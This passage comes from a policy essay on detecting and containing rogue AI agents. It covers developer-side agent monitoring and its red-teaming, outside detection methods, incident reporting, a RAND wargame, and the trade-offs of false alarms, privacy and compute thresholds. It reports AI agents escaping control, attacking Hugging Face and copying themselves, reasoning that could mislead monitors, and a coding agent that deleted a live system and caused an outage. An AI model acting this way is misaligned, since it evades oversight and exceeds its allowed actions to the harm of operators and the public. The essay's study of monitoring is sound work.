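Honest customers would bear part of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, who sells servers for the American company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company's Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supports the aim but worries about delays and about treating a whole region as suspect.

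Customer lists also give Nvidia considerable power. The company makes the most sought-after chips, decides which neoclouds get them, and now learns who those neoclouds' customers are. A public regulator could hold the same information under rules about how long to keep it and who may see it. That would protect customers from Nvidia, but they would have to trust the government with the list.

### Watching agents inside the developer

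AI developers are in the best position to catch a rogue deployment early. They can see their agents' commands and messages, often their written reasoning, and which jobs are running on the company's machines. An agent's reasoning might mislead a monitor, but a job still uses computing power, and someone should be able to identify who requested it. Checking jobs this way works only if the developer keeps records for individual machines, since 16 chips would be too few to notice in the totals of a company with more than a million.

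Monitoring at this scale requires other AI models, because people can't read everything the agents write. If a monitor reads all of it and costs a tenth as much to run as the agents, it adds 10 percent to the computing bill. It may also read employees' code and conversations, or customers' documents. A developer can limit this intrusion on privacy by having people look only at the cases the monitor flags and recording who looked.

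Independent tests in 2026 found gaps in this kind of monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, describes three weeks of testing by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who had deep access to the system OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every evaluation and reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

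That change covers the type of work in which the July incident began, and it is a good sign that OpenAI let outsiders look for weaknesses and publish what they found. But wider monitoring would not necessarily have stopped the July agents sooner, because OpenAI's staff had already noticed suspicious activity on 27 June and decided to let the tests continue. A company also needs to decide beforehand what evidence is enough to stop a run and who has to stop it. Otherwise, staff under pressure to finish a test have to make that decision themselves.

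### Looking from outside

*Signals in the Noise* considers what people could detect without a developer's cooperation. Its five authors interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They identified 12 kinds of trace and gave priority to three methods:

- **Reading what users publish.** People often post their conversations with AI systems, and researchers can search these for deception or scheming. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
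- **Watching infrastructure.** Public technical records can show unexpected connections or new copies of a system.
- **Comparing words with actions.** An AI may give its operators a plausible account of a job while doing something much larger.

The interviewees thought an AI's output gave better clues than the timing of its activity. They were particularly suspicious of an agent that did far more than its task required, or that used very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal.

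These methods vary in how much they depend on private data. Anyone can read published conversations. The authors rate detecting unexpected copies as hard for outsiders but highly feasible for somebody with regulatory access to companies' records. They also argue that the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent using such a model has to contact one of them at every step of its reasoning. This argument is convincing for agents that use closed models over the Internet. The authors acknowledge that outsiders can see much less when an agent runs entirely on local machines, which a capable agent could do because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

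They also consider a less dramatic case, in which an institution legally deploys an AI that gradually exceeds what its operators intended. They think this case is more urgent because it requires no new abilities. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. Without escaping or hiding anything, the agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix, which caused a 13-hour outage.

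Monitoring an AI in this position also means monitoring the people who review its requests. An organisation could record how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they refuse one. If the time falls from 24 minutes to 14 seconds and refusals stop, the AI may have become very reliable, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The organisation could find out which by having someone else carefully examine a random sample of requests.

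When the paper came out on 23 June 2026, the researchers knew of no confirmed incident on which to test their methods. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks later. The agents had left thousands of posts on public websites that outsiders could have found, but Hugging Face and OpenAI detected the activity from private records. The researchers call public information complementary and say that it can't detect a loss of control by itself in real time or with high confidence.

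One proposal is an international monitoring body independent of AI developers and of any one country. Its proponents think philanthropic money could start it now. Such a body could notice patterns that each company would rather keep quiet about, but it would need rules for handling accusations, because a mistaken public report that a hospital's AI had gone rogue could frighten patients and harm an innocent company.

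### Who would receive an alarm

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. If both companies had reported to the same place, somebody might have seen the connection sooner.

Some laws now require developers to report incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying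 its own weights out.

Reporting deadlines of 5 or 15 days are useful for learning from an incident, but they are much too slow for stopping an agent that can copy itself in an hour. An emergency report would have to go to someone who is awake, knows what to ask and can call the cloud companies involved. It could be very short, for example a list of affected accounts and machines, with the explanation to follow. Companies will be more willing to report early if they don't risk a penalty for a false alarm.

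RAND tested what officials might do with an alarm that doesn't identify the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which about 50 people took part. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

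The participants' response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading |

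The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess about who was responsible for an attack could therefore start a war with the country whose cooperation it most needed. Participants in every run suggested investing in faster ways to analyse and attribute attacks by AI. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

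Attribution seemed so important partly because the exercise was designed to hide the attacker's identity in the first half. Each run also lasted only two hours, and the participants had not prepared. But the responses do conflict, regardless of how the exercise presents them, and the July incident showed that a victim may not know at first that its attacker is an AI.

Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised. Attribution matters most for deciding whom to threaten and whom to ask for help. If officials are willing, those decisions can sometimes wait a few days while technicians contain the damage.

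### False alarms and surveillance

Rogue AIs are likely to be rare among the customers of cloud companies, so even an accurate check would mostly flag honest customers. Suppose a million customers rent AI chips and ten of them are fronts for a rogue AI. A check that catches 90 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag nine fronts and about 10,000 honest customers, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. At an hour per case, one investigator would need about five years of full-time work to go through them.

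A second check can help a great deal if it uses different information. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about eight rogue AIs and 100 honest customers would remain flagged, or one real case in 13. A cloud company could investigate that many accounts, but far too many would belong to honest customers to justify cutting anyone off automatically. The company could first ask the customer a question, and pause the account only if the answer made no sense.

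Some kinds of monitoring threaten privacy more than others. A record of where a data centre's chips are located reveals very little about any individual. A list of cloud customers reveals more, and a system that reads what people ask an AI could expose their health, politics or business plans. Governments could also use information collected for AI safety against journalists or opponents, so collecting less of it protects people better than promising to use it well.

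Barnett answers the privacy objection by arguing that waiting could lead to much more surveillance. Before anybody has trained a dangerous model, it may be enough to monitor a few hundred large sites. If the weights of such a model spread, governments would have to look for small clusters in offices and perhaps in homes. This is a good reason to begin with large sites, but it doesn't justify every form of early monitoring, because governments could later extend a system built for large data centres to small ones without the public debate that a new system would receive.

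### Advantages for large firms

Monitoring tends to favour large companies because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A $10 million annual bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. Barnett also recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from the cloud instead. This would keep the chips where governments can find them, but universities and start-ups would depend even more on a few large suppliers, some of which compete with them.

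The argument became more heated in November 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, tests by outsiders and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training runs, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

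Sacks's charge is plausible. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and companies often welcome rules they already follow. But the most burdensome of Amodei's proposals would fall on frontier developers, including his own company. A waiting period would hurt the leader most, because the companies behind it could use the time to catch up. The rules might also work whatever the motive behind them. For example, evaluators inside a company could have asked why the tests continued after 27 June.

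Lawmakers can reduce the advantage for large firms by applying the duties only above a computing threshold, as Barnett's regime does for training. A university with a few hundred chips would then have nothing to report. A public body could also pay for the outside tests and choose who does them, so that smaller firms wouldn't bear the cost and developers couldn't pick lenient evaluators. But any exemption for small users becomes riskier as small computers become more capable.

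### Falling hardware needs

Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 190,000 H100s needed to train a model like Grok 4 in three months would shrink to 16 after about eight and a half years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either rate would last that long, but even the slower one would eventually make a register of large clusters useless for preventing the training of a model of that ability.

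Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each below the size at which monitoring begins. Barnett suggests lowering that size or limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, either of which would mean watching more people.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Continued progress in training methods is one of the five, because nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. The proposed remedy is to restrict research that makes AI generally more capable. This is the most burdensome part of the regime, because it would limit what scientists may study and share, and inspectors might have to interview them regularly about their work. The restrictions would also be hard to enforce once AI systems could do the research themselves.

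Falling hardware needs do less damage to monitoring if the purpose of monitoring is to buy time. At the slower rate of decline, a model that needs 190,000 chips today would still need enough chips for inspectors to detect it for some years, and people could use that time to repair software and prepare for outbreaks. At the faster rate, they would have very little time. Governments could measure the decline by having researchers train models to the same standard each year and record the computing required, then lower the reporting threshold to match.

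Checks on DNA orders and payments would still work, because they don't depend on how much hardware the AI has.
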